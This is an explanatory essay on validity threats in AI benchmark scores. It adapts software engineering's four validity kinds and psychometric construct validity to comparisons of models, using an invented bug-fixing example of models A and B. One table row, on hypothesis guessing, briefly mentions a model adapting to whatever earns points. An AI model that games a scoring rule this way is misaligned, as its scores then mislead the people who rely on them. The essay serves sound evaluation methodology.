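# Threats to validity in AI benchmarks, and what software engineering's validity taxonomy adds

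## What a benchmark score is taken to show, and the four kinds of validity

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, people often treat the scores as summaries of what a model can do and how safe it is, and the scores influence which models get adopted and what researchers work on next. Validity concerns whether a score supports such conclusions about a model's abilities and safety.

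Researchers in empirical software engineering, who use observation and experiment to study how people build software, have a standard vocabulary for threats to construct, internal, conclusion and external validity. Cruzes and ben Othmane describe a threat as "a specific way in which a study might be wrong" in *Threats to Validity in Empirical Software Security Research*. The vocabulary is older than software engineering and comes from research on education and social programmes. AI researchers have recently begun to apply it to their own work.

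### From score to claim

Getting from a set of tasks to a statement about a model takes several steps. The benchmark's developers first collect items, which are the individual tasks. In a bug-fixing benchmark, an item might be a code repository as it stood before a known repair, plus a description of the bug. A harness then runs the model on each item. The harness includes the software, prompts and tools the model runs with, and limits such as whether it may execute code and how long it may keep trying. A scoring rule turns each attempt into a number, such as 1 if the repaired code passes a set of tests and 0 if it does not, and the score is the sum of these numbers. The last step is to make a capability claim, a statement about what the system can do that goes beyond the score itself.

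So the score always depends on more than the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) refers to a configuration of model, scaffold and budget, where the scaffold is the part of the harness that gives the model its prompts and carries out its actions. Two laboratories can honestly report different scores for the same model if they use different scaffolds or budgets.

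The claim usually names a construct, the property that the designers want the test to measure, such as reasoning or the ability to fix bugs. Nobody can observe a construct directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists some of the decisions between construct and score: which capability to target, how to turn it into tasks, how to adapt the items for AI systems, and which metric to use. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks, unlike rulers and scales, measure abstract constructs indirectly, and that no definite metric for those constructs exists. Even an error-free count of passed tests can therefore leave it unclear which property the tests measure.

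An invented example will make this easier to follow. Models A and B each attempt the same 500 bug-fixing tasks, drawn from 12 code repositories. A solves 310 of them and B solves 290, which is 62% against 58%. Here are some things a person might conclude:

- A solved 20 more of these tasks than B did.
- A would also solve more than B on a fresh set of similar tasks.
- A is the better programmer.
- A software company that now uses B should switch to A.

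An accurate log is nearly enough to support the first statement. The last one requires facts about the company, prices and what its programmers do each day, which the 500 tasks don't contain. The data are the same for every statement, so it makes little sense to ask whether the benchmark "is valid" without specifying which conclusion someone wants to draw.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) take the same position in the standard textbook on the subject, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. They use "validity" to mean the approximate truth of an inference, and they deny that a design or method can itself be valid. Even a randomised experiment can lead to a false conclusion if many participants drop out or the sample is too small. Their opening illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers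 with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst examined the performances and concluded that Hans was responding to subtle signs of when the researchers expected the tapping to start and stop. Hans did tap the right number of times, but it was wrong to infer from this that he could do arithmetic.

For AI benchmarks, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that before treating a difference in scores as a difference in capability, authors should state the interpretation they intend, the population it covers, how they ran the test and what decision the result is for. One paragraph is enough for this, and without it a critic has no definite claim to test.

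### How the four kinds came about

The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished two of the four kinds, internal and external validity, in 1957. In 1963, Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* developed the distinction for educational researchers, who often cannot assign pupils to classes at random. Internal validity concerned whether the treatment made a difference in the particular experiment. External validity concerned the populations, settings and variables to which the effect generalises. Campbell and Stanley checked 16 experimental designs against 12 threats, eight to internal validity and four to external validity. They regarded internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret an experiment, but warned that the two kinds are "frequently at odds", since a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other. Campbell recalled decades later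 that they were partly responding to the 1950s enthusiasm for randomised experiments, which had left students thinking that randomisation took care of everything.

Thomas Cook and Campbell expanded the pair to four in 1979, adding statistical conclusion validity and construct validity. The 2002 book by Shadish and colleagues kept the four but extended construct and external validity to every element of a study. Construct validity had mostly concerned the names researchers give to their treatments and measurements, and external validity had concerned only people and settings. Under the broader definition, calling a benchmark's 12 repositories "real-world software" is a construct inference in its own right, open to challenge even if every test in them works perfectly.

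The earliest empirical study in software engineering dates from 1967, according to *The Evolution of Empirical Methods in Software Engineering* (Felderer and Travassos, 2019). In it, Grant and Sackman compared developers who worked online at a terminal with developers who submitted their programs to the computer in batches. Such early studies set their goals and measures ad hoc. The four kinds of validity were introduced to the field by a textbook, *Experimentation in Software Engineering* (Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, current edition 2024), which follows the 1979 version of them. The textbook deals mainly with experiments that evaluate methods, techniques and tools, and a comparison of two AI models on programming tasks appears to be such an experiment.

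### What each kind guards

Wohlin and colleagues explain the four kinds of validity with a diagram that Figueiredo, in *Experiment Planning*, and Cantone (2018) reproduce in their lecture slides. On the upper level, theory, a cause leads to an effect. On the lower level, observation, a treatment (the factor the experimenter varies) leads to an outcome. Each kind of validity concerns a link in this diagram. In Grant and Sackman's study, the theory might be that direct access to a computer makes programmers more productive. The two researchers could observe only a group with terminals, a group without, and some measure of how each performed.

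- Conclusion validity, also called statistical validity, guards the link between treatment and outcome as a matter of numbers. It is the degree to which the data support the existence and size of a difference. With a handful of programmers in each group, a gap could easily come from chance.
- Internal validity guards the same link as a matter of cause. It is the degree to which the factor that gets the credit produced the difference. Had the more experienced programmers ended up at the terminals, experience might explain the whole gap.
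- Construct validity guards the two vertical links, from cause down to treatment and from effect down to outcome. For a benchmark, it is the degree to which the tasks and scores stand for the construct that the claim names. Hours spent on one program may be a poor stand-in for productivity.
- External validity guards the way out of the study, back to the general relation between cause and effect. It is the degree to which a result holds for other systems, tasks, settings and times.

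Teachers and researchers disagree about the order in which to consider the four kinds of validity. Perry, in *Empirical Studies in Software Engineering*, starts with the construct (are we testing what we mean to test?) and makes each later kind depend on the ones before it. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, adapt the four kinds to research on large, general-purpose AI models and start with the statistics. They first ask whether an estimate is reliable given a finite sample, and then whether it reflects a genuine causal effect. A genuine effect is informative only if it carries over to the model one cares about and if the treatment and outcome match the research question. Under Perry's order, a benchmark that tests the wrong thing fails at once, however much data there is. Under König and colleagues' order, a researcher would first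 find a real effect and then discover that it isn't the one they meant to measure. Both orders can lead to the same verdict, but a researcher with limited time will check different things first.

Authors also use these labels differently, so it is safer to go by what an author describes than by the heading above it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* uses "internal validity" to mean that scores accurately reflect the capabilities a benchmark targets, which is construct validity in Wohlin's terms. *Beyond Surface Metrics* (2026), a study of AI coding benchmarks, puts internal and construct validity under a single heading, where it reports that one investigator alone classified 944 benchmark tasks. Usage is inconsistent within software engineering too. In *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023) found that two-thirds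 of the articles they examined in their field did not use the definition of construct validity they had given.

Ecological validity, as the term is now commonly used, is how closely a study's setting resembles the real setting of use. Shadish and colleagues complain that people confuse it with external validity, and note that it originally named a method of sampling settings and participants to reflect the place where the results will apply. A realistic study can still produce results that don't generalize. For example, one model may lead another on bug reports from working repositories but lose that lead on the next dozen repositories. A result from small artificial exercises, meanwhile, might hold almost everywhere. Resemblance to real use is a reason to expect that a result will carry over, but only further testing can show that it does.

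### Four ways to be wrong about A and B

The third conclusion above, that A is the better programmer, can be wrong in ways that fall under each of the four headings, even if everyone recorded the results honestly.

Statistically, the 500 tasks are not independent trials, because they come from 12 repositories and tasks from the same repository share code, conventions and quirks. If A happens to do well on one large repository, that luck may account for most of its 20-task lead. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which lists threats of all four kinds for psychological research on language models, warns of a similar mistake in which researchers treat many outputs from one model as if they came from independent participants, and so overstate their sample size.

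Suppose next that A ran in a harness that allowed an hour per task, while B had 20 minutes. A's lead might then be due to the extra time rather than the model, which is a threat to internal validity. Shadish and colleagues recommend asking three questions about any such threat: how it would apply in this case, whether it is plausible or merely possible, and whether it pushes in the same direction as the observed result. The last question is easy to forget. If B had been given the extra time instead, the difference would probably have helped B, so it could hardly explain A's lead.

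The kind of threat a flaw poses can also change with the wording of the claim, so a critic cannot classify the flaw by looking at the benchmark alone. If the claim is only that A with an hour beats B with 20 minutes, the time limits are part of the treatment and no longer undermine the causal claim. Whether A would still lead under other limits is then a question of external validity. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* makes this point about limits on the amount of text an agent may process.

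The construct is broader than fixing bugs that someone else has already described. Programmers also design systems and work out what vague requests mean. Even within bug fixing, a repair can pass the tests and break something they don't cover. A could pass more tests than B even if B writes code that a colleague would rather take over.

Finally, the lead might hold for these 12 repositories but not for a bank's old code in a different programming language. Shadish and colleagues consider the most important variations to be usually those that reverse the sign of an effect, more than those that change its size. A buyer who must pick one model can accept a lead that shrinks from four points to two on the buyer's own code, but the benchmark would be misleading if the lead became a deficit there.

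All four objections were easy to find in an example made up to produce them. It is harder to tell whether applying the taxonomy to a real benchmark would show why a claim failed, or would have let someone foresee the failure. The other question is where the taxonomy's assumptions stop holding. Campbell and his successors had in mind experiments in which someone deliberately varies one thing to see what happens to another, but nobody made A by varying one thing about B.

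## The view that comparing AI models is an experiment, so all four kinds apply

Some comparisons of AI models come much closer to an experiment than the one between A and B. Suppose B's developer adds a large collection of repaired bugs to B's training data, trains the model again and calls the result A. The developer has now varied one thing, which is a candidate cause of A's four extra points. Developers constantly ask what a change does, such as whether a new data source would improve reasoning or whether a larger model would respond better to later training. Campbell devised his categories for such questions.

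König and colleagues make this argument most carefully. They treat all research on how to train large, general-purpose models as an attempt to estimate causal effects, usually without the resources to run the proper experiment.

### The effect of a change in training

They define the effect of a change as follows:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

- ψ (psi) is the training recipe, meaning everything about the training that a developer can control, such as the model's architecture, its data and the random seeds.
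- a is the treatment, here the addition of repaired bugs to the data.
- y is the outcome, which can be any property the researcher cares about. Here it is the benchmark score.
- y(a) is the outcome with the change, and y(∅) is the outcome of the unmodified recipe.
- E[… | ψ] is the expected value for that recipe, an average over the random variation that nobody controls.
- τ (tau) is the treatment effect, the difference between the two averages.

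With one training run of each kind, the developer's estimate of τ is 62 minus 58, or four points. The ideal experiment would train many models with the repaired bugs and many without, and compare the averages. At the largest scale, developers can train a model only once, so they have to approximate this experiment.

Each kind of validity then becomes an equation that the approximation might violate. Write β̂ for the estimate from a finite sample and β for the true value. Statistical validity requires that β̂ ≈ β. Internal validity requires that β = τ, so that the association equals the causal effect. External validity requires the effect to be the same under the recipe studied, ψ′, as under the recipe of interest, ψ, so that τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′). Construct validity requires the effect to stay the same when a′ replaces the treatment a, so that τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ), and likewise when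 y′ replaces the outcome y.

The equations help separate external validity from construct validity, a boundary that Shadish and colleagues left blurry. If adding the repaired bugs helps a small model but not a large one, external validity has failed. If the developer instead saves money by giving the finished model a little extra training on the bugs, the causal question has changed, and the threat is to construct validity.

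### What cheaper research gives up

Researchers have three main ways of avoiding the full cost, and König and colleagues work out which kinds of validity each one endangers.

The proxy approach replaces part of the ideal experiment with something that requires fewer resources, most often by training small models and extrapolating to a large one. A developer can train many small models and control how they differ, so statistical and internal validity are fairly safe. External validity is weaker because the results may not hold for the large model. Extrapolation sometimes works very well, and one team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models that used a thousandth of the computing power. But several groups have found that such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same, and experiments on small models cannot reveal an ability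 that emerges only above a certain size. Only training and testing a larger model can settle whether the extrapolation is sound.

Researchers can also keep the full-size model but use a proxy for the treatment or the outcome, which threatens construct validity. To estimate how much private text a model leaks, they often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on several passes over the same documents. In ordinary pretraining, a model may see a document only once, and documents from early in the run typically leave little trace. Fine-tuning experiments therefore tend to overestimate the leak, and a developer who relies on them may give up performance for protection the model didn't need. Proxy outcomes can also mislead. Some methods estimate a full benchmark score from a small subset of the items, but they fail for the best-performing models, where an error is most likely to change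 which model someone picks.

In the observational approach, researchers train nothing and look for patterns among models that others have released. Newer model families need far less computing power to reach a given score, but their architecture may not be the reason, because developers have also increasingly tuned their training data towards benchmark tasks over the same years. Calendar time is therefore a confounder that influences both the architecture and the score. Some laboratories also introduce selection bias by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best result. These problems mainly threaten internal validity, and researchers cannot tell how serious they are from the released scores alone. Samples are small because few large models come with full documentation. Researchers can pool several model families to get a larger sample, but the average effect may not hold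 for the family they care about.

In the single-run approach, the experiment takes place within one training run. A study of memorisation, for instance, can treat documents as the units, inclusion in the training set as the treatment, and the model's prediction error on each document as the outcome. There are enough documents to support statistical conclusions. However, training on one document changes the parameters that the model uses for all the others, so treating one unit affects the outcomes of the rest. This interference threatens internal validity, and König and colleagues find little discussion of it in the literature. The result is also an average, which may not hold for any particular document. To find individual effects, some researchers plant random marker data in the training run and calculate what the result would be without it. Depending on the method, the markers have a negligible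 effect on the model or lower its accuracy by as much as 5%.

Each of these approaches is open to at least one of the four kinds of threat, so all four are worth considering. Comparing the original A and B, which are finished products from different developers, would count as an observational study with a sample of two.

König and colleagues themselves point out a large gap in the argument. They ask which new threats arise from approximating the ideal experiment with fewer resources. A benchmark that measures the wrong thing would also do so in the ideal experiment, and they call such problems "mostly orthogonal" to their own. They leave others to decide whether a score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, reflects general reasoning ability. Their framework therefore strongly supports applying the taxonomy to the claim that "the repaired bugs raised the score", but it assumes the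 further step to "the repaired bugs made the model better at fixing bugs".

### Validity without a treatment

*Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) applies the categories of Shadish and colleagues to a case that looks more like everyday benchmarking. In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples, such as graded essays, to predict the labels of new ones. Researchers then measure its accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. Usually there is no treatment, just a performance figure and a conclusion about whether the model is good enough to use.

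Anglin keeps all four kinds but has to adjust two of them. External validity becomes a matter of whether the model's predictions stay accurate for other people, settings and times, rather than whether a causal effect holds for them. Internal validity matters only when someone draws a causal conclusion, for example by using an automatic essay grader to find out whether a teaching programme worked.

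The other two kinds carry over almost unchanged. Two researchers announced that their model could recognise criminals from photographs of faces. Critics pointed out that the non-criminals' pictures came from personal and professional websites, where people tend to smile, while the criminals' pictures came from formal identification photos, where they tend not to. The model had apparently learned to detect smiles, so even if the accuracy figure was correct, "criminality" would be the wrong name for what it measured. For the statistical kind, Anglin gives the example of a model that predicts college graduation and correctly identifies 75% of the students who graduate. The margin of error is 0.8 percentage points with about 11,220 graduates in the test data, but it would be 15 points with only 34.

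Anglin concedes that Shadish and colleagues might object to this use of their work, since they put internal validity first. Departing from that order seems acceptable, because someone who only wants to know which of two existing models will solve more tasks can still check the other three kinds of validity.

The categories can fit AI research, and the failures they describe recur across it. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers in 2021 and found the same failures in computer vision, language processing, recommender systems and other fields. They used only two categories. Internal validity covered anything that goes wrong within a single benchmark, and external validity covered whether progress on a benchmark carries over to other problems.

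Many of their cases would be familiar to an experimenter. In metric learning, where a model learns to place similar items close together, researchers re-ran competing methods with the same underlying network and the same amount of tuning. The differences between the best methods nearly disappeared, so most of the apparent progress had come from better networks and more tuning. PPO, a popular algorithm for learning by trial and error, outperforms its predecessor TRPO, but more of the improvement comes from small refinements in the code than from the new algorithm. Measurement was also a problem, since different settings for BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, could change a result by up to 1.8 points, while only 0.14 points separated the two leading systems on one dataset.

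Liao and colleagues also report that studies of several well-known benchmarks and more than 100 machine-learning competitions found little or no overfitting to the test sets, even though researchers had reused popular ones for a decade to choose between models. Textbooks warn against this reuse because models can end up fitted to that particular test. Even a plausible threat therefore needs checking before anyone discounts a result because of it.

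### Named threats and their remedies

Besides the four kinds of validity, software engineering offers a stock of specific threats with known countermeasures. Neto and Conte, in *A conceptual model to address threats to validity in controlled experiments* (2013), collected them from 166 papers that reported threats in controlled experiments. They found 39 threats to internal validity with 95 actions to address them, 9 to external validity with 23 actions, 10 to construct validity with 21, and 8 to conclusion validity with 19. That is an average of more than two actions per threat.

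Cantone's *Validity Evaluation* sets out 33 threats for students, following the same scheme as Wohlin and colleagues' textbook. The table below pairs ten of them with counterparts in AI benchmarking. The remedies come from the works discussed above and from *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), which has specific advice for new benchmarks. For example, it recommends including canary strings, unique pieces of text that make it possible to recognise the benchmark's files in training data.

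| Threat and kind | In a study of programmers | In a benchmark | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low statistical power (conclusion) | Too few participants to reveal a real difference | Too few items to tell two models apart | Anglin: report confidence intervals and enlarge the test set |
| Fishing (conclusion) | The researcher searches for a particular result | A developer tries many variants and publishes the best score | Anglin: choose between variants on separate data, then use the test data once |
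| Instrumentation (internal) | Badly designed forms distort the data | Different versions of the scoring code give different scores | Liao and colleagues: use one standard scoring library |
| History (internal) | The session takes place just after a holiday | Newer models have different training data as well as a new architecture | König and colleagues, citing earlier work: fine-tune all the models on the same task data before comparing them |
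| Selection (internal) | Volunteers are more motivated than other programmers | The new method starts from a better network or gets more tuning | Liao and colleagues: give every method the same network and tuning budget |
| Testing (internal) | Participants respond differently to a test they have taken before | The training data include the benchmark's items | *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*: hold back some items and add canary strings |
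| Mono-operation bias (construct) | One program stands for programming in general | One dataset stands for a whole skill | Liao and colleagues: use several datasets and metrics |
| Hypothesis guessing (construct) | Participants guess the aim and change their behaviour | A developer or model adapts to whatever earns points | Anglin: make sure that what earns points belongs to the construct |
| Interaction of setting and treatment (external) | Participants work on toy programs or with outdated tools | A model's lead disappears on another kind of code | Anglin: keep one whole setting out of development and test there |
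| Interaction of history and treatment (external) | A survey on software safety goes out the day after a crash | A result from one year no longer holds the next | Anglin: test again at intervals, with current data |

Some of these analogies fit better than others. Low statistical power means the same thing in a study of programmers and in a comparison of models. "Testing" originally concerned people who remember an earlier session, and contamination resembles that only loosely, because a model may have been trained on the answers as well as the questions. Several of Cantone's other threats have no obvious counterpart for models, such as resentful demoralisation, in which participants who get the less attractive treatment stop trying.

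A remedy for one threat can also make another worse. Software engineers know this from experiments with students, who are easy to recruit in large, similar groups. Using them helps conclusion validity but harms external validity, because students aren't professionals. The table's remedy for history is to fine-tune every model on the same task data. This removes an unfair advantage, but the researcher then learns how well each model adapts to the task, when the original question was what its pretraining had achieved. Anglin describes a related dilemma with automatic essay graders that favour long essays. If students find out, they may write longer essays without writing better ones. Keeping the scoring method secret would prevent this, but people have a reasonable claim to know how a system makes important decisions about them.

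Mono-operation bias is probably the easiest item in the table to act on. Liao and colleagues examined 103 machine-learning papers from 2016 to 2021 and found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer, and a similar share used at most two metrics. They don't recommend a number, since the right one depends on the task. A and B's scores draw on 12 repositories, which gives some variety, but they still rely on one type of task and one scoring rule.

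### When authors use the labels differently

The shared vocabulary is less useful when people use its terms inconsistently, and the paper on agent logs that used "internal validity" to mean construct validity is one of several examples. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), to which 75 experts contributed, uses "internal validity" for the reliability of a benchmark's measurements, and gives too few items and false labels as examples of problems. In Wohlin's terms, too few items is a threat to conclusion validity, while false labels mainly threaten construct validity, because agreeing with a wrong answer key isn't the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, call construct validity "an external validity issue", which merges two of the four categories.

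Liao and colleagues also put small test sets, label errors and contaminated data under internal validity. Deborah Raji co-wrote all three of these works, so they are not independent evidence of confusion. But other authors depart from the textbook in their own ways. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) defines internal validity much as Campbell did, then makes it a prerequisite for construct validity. *Making Intelligence* (2022) uses the term for what researchers measure when they test a model on held-out examples from the dataset that supplied its training data, even though such a test need not involve cause and effect.

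*Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025), written by software engineers, uses "internal validity" for errors and biases that arise while carrying out a study, such as subjective judgement in classifying benchmarks. So unfamiliarity with software engineering, the field that popularised the taxonomy, can't fully explain this usage.

Some of the variation is harmless. An author with only two categories, inside the benchmark and outside it, has to put sample size inside. This scheme is coherent, and Liao and colleagues define their terms clearly. Readers will misunderstand it only if they assume the words have their four-category meanings. The fault lies mainly with authors who use the labels without defining them.

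The taxonomy is partly to blame, though, because its categories overlap. Confounding, the standard threat to internal validity, appeared under construct validity in the example of the photographs of supposed criminals. Cantone lists violated assumptions of statistical tests under both construct and conclusion validity. Anglin quotes the methodologist Melvin Mark, who said a validity typology is not a set of mutually exclusive categories but "a device, an aid". Even careful users will therefore sometimes put the same flaw in different categories.

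Classifying a threat under the wrong kind of validity does harm when it leads people to the wrong fix. Suppose that 30 of the 500 bug-fixing tasks have faulty tests that reject correct repairs, and a reviewer reports only "a problem with internal validity". The benchmark's developers might think they have too few tasks and collect another 500 by the same method. Their margin of error would shrink, but they would probably end up with about 60 tasks with faulty tests. If the reviewer had written that the tests for 30 tasks reject correct repairs, the developers would have known what to fix.

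## The view that a benchmark is a measuring instrument, so construct validity comes first

Faulty tests that reject correct repairs would matter even if nobody had run model B. Suppose only A attempts the 500 tasks, it solves 310, and its developer announces that A is good at fixing bugs. Someone trained in experiments has little to check, because there is no treatment and no difference to explain. We can still ask whether solving 310 tasks is evidence of skill at fixing bugs, which is the question König and colleagues left to others.

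Psychologists and educational researchers have long faced this question with tests for people. Like a benchmark, an intelligence test is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its results matter because people use them to infer something nobody can observe. If a benchmark is the same kind of instrument, researchers should find out what it measures before they use it to compare anything, because more data and tighter controls can't make up for skipping this step.

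### Evidence for something nobody can observe

The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained the idea at length. They list four ways to validate a test:

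- Predictive validation compares scores with a later outcome that the tester cares about, called a criterion. An employer may have no interest in how well people manipulate blocks, but a block test might predict how well they will work.
- Concurrent validation compares scores with a criterion measured at about the same time, for example when a multiple-choice spelling test is meant to replace dictation.
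- Content validation shows that the items are a fair sample of a defined universe of tasks.
- Construct validation is necessary when no criterion and no universe of tasks fully defines the quality of interest.

Cronbach and Meehl's main example of construct validation is a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition, and the psychologist then needs other results. In the example, scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and .68 with an established anxiety scale. These results are convergent evidence, which shows that measures of the same construct agree. Scores have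 almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition theory. This is discriminant evidence, which shows that the test doesn't track things it shouldn't. The psychologist's claim depends on whether a theory of anxiety can account for the whole pattern, rather than on any single correlation. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs to one another and to observations.

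A's developer could look for the same kinds of evidence. If the 500 tasks measure skill at fixing bugs, models that do well on them should also do well on other people's bug-fixing tests, and the scores should correlate more strongly with those tests than with a history quiz. If both correlations are equally high, the benchmark may only measure a model's general ability, and the developer has no grounds for claiming that it measures bug fixing in particular.

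Sometimes correlations also give rough numerical bounds. Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound for the relevant part. Creativity would then account for somewhere between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. Whether the test measures creativity is therefore a matter of degree, and this estimate of the degree is still vague.

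Cronbach and Meehl argue that a test that responds to coaching can still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves pupils' schoolwork, but is a poor one if only the scores improve. Their argument applies almost directly to the developer who added repaired bugs to B's training data, who can check whether the retrained model also fixes more bugs that look nothing like the benchmark's. This check tests an assumption in the experimental framework, that if the repaired bugs raised the score, they also made the model better at fixing bugs.

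### What the test leaves out and what else gets in

Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* sorted the threats to construct validity into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct reliably affects the score.

Irrelevant influences can push scores in either direction. A test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading gives poor readers scores that are too low. A program repair benchmark would likewise underrate a model if its harness accepted repairs only in a strict format that the model often gets wrong. A reading test that uses a famous passage gives scores that are too high to people who already know the passage. Contamination, where a model has seen the test items in training, can inflate benchmark scores in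 the same way.

Messick thinks every test has both kinds of threat, and that fixing one can make the other worse. If the benchmark's developers added tasks with vague instructions, they would cover more of what programmers do, but they might also reward models for guessing what a particular author had in mind. Whether that guessing is irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers adopted as a goal. People who disagree about whether a benchmark is fair to a model may therefore be disagreeing about what it should measure.

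### A chain of inferences

Michael Kane, who works on educational testing, recast validation as checking an argument. The tester states the conclusion, breaks the path from score to conclusion into steps, and finds support for each step. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one can be enough to undermine the conclusion.

In 1992 Kane applied this method to a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, and examined seven assumptions. Messick noticed that none of them concerned how the scores were added up. In a total score, strength in one algebra skill can offset weakness in another, even if calculus requires both. A's total of 310 has the same problem, because it doesn't show whether A fixed hard bugs or many trivial ones. An argument can therefore look complete and still lack a step, and a checklist of common steps helps to find what is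 missing.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, provide such a checklist for benchmarks. Their general scheme is M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that the measurement M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies the inference I. They describe five common inferences and give conditions that would be sufficient for each, though weaker conditions may be enough. The middle column of the table below restates the inferences for the running example.

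| Inference | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | A would also beat B on new tasks from the same source | The tasks are independent of the models, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | A would also beat B on other bug-fixing benchmarks | Results hold up across related tasks and data, and the score is informative about other metrics |
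| Conceptualisation | A is better at fixing bugs | The tasks capture what is essential to bug fixing, the data represent the relevant kinds of bug, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do much better than the best one tested | The models are varied, the data are plentiful, and no missing information explains the failures |
| Decision | The company should switch to A | The decision rule reflects what the company values, is fair to the groups it affects, and has no harmful wider effects |

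Freiesleben and Zezulka test the scheme on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Researchers long treated it as a measure of progress in image recognition. When a team rebuilt the dataset by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also stayed almost the same when another team tested 16 models on other image datasets. The scoring rule is harder to defend. A model gets five guesses per image, so for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer it could answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" and get full marks. If it instead guessed two other breeds of schnauzer and some objects visible in the street, it would get nothing. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not claims about how often they will be wrong elsewhere.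 By the same reasoning, a coding benchmark might support the claim that model A is better than model B at fixing bugs, but not the claim that A can fix 62% of bugs.

Low scores should be interpreted with the same care. In a 2017 competition, 160 teams tried to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, and the best score on any outcome was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is much better evidence that predictions from the data usually available will be poor than that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The dataset had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, and later interviews turned up influences the survey never recorded. Someone who argues from a low benchmark score that AI models can't do a task also has to rule out missing information.

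### Does the construct always come first?

Messick wanted to bring all evidence about a test under construct validity, including how well it predicts outcomes and what happens when people use it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, reject this and keep five kinds apart:

- content validity, whether the test covers the relevant cases;
- criterion validity, whether it agrees with or predicts a known standard;
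- construct validity, whether it measures the intended construct;
- external validity, whether the result holds in other settings;
- consequential validity, whether the effects of using the test are acceptable.

The kinds of validity that need the most work depend on the claim. Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its ability to answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is directly measurable, so a reliable correlation between the two would be enough to support a claim about that ability, even if nobody agreed on what "mathematical reasoning" is. The claim that the model reasons like a human expert is about a construct and needs much more evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same distinction to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, which is good support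 for a claim about answering questions of this type. A claim about general reasoning is harder to support because it is still unclear whether high scores reflect reasoning or specialised knowledge and memory.

People disagree about whether construct validity comes first. A company choosing between models A and B could do without a theory of bug fixing if the benchmark reliably predicted which model does better on the company's own code. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this argument and accepted it for a fixed criterion, but pointed out that counsellors have to predict behaviour in new situations for which nobody has a correlation. People use general-purpose AI models for many tasks that nobody has tested, so their position is closer to the counsellor's than to that of the employer with the block test. Prediction is therefore enough for a single, well-defined use, but construct validity should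 come first when the claim names a construct or has to cover untested uses.

Constructs depend on theories, but theories of what AI models can do are underdeveloped. Salaudeen and colleagues say AI still lacks an explicit nomological network. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that it is unclear how language models' "cognition" works or whether it can be meaningfully compared with human cognition.

### What 445 benchmarks report

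Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, investigated how much of this evidence benchmark designers provide. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, screening by a language model left 522, and a manual check left 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark for large language models. A team of 29 experts then coded these papers with a detailed questionnaire. The main results were:

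- 78.2% define the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested.
- Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% take all their items from whatever data were readily available, and another 27.0% do so in part.
- 53.4% offer evidence of construct validity.
- 35.2% compare their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena.
- 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

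Combining the first two percentages, only about 41% of the benchmarks come with a definition that is widely agreed.

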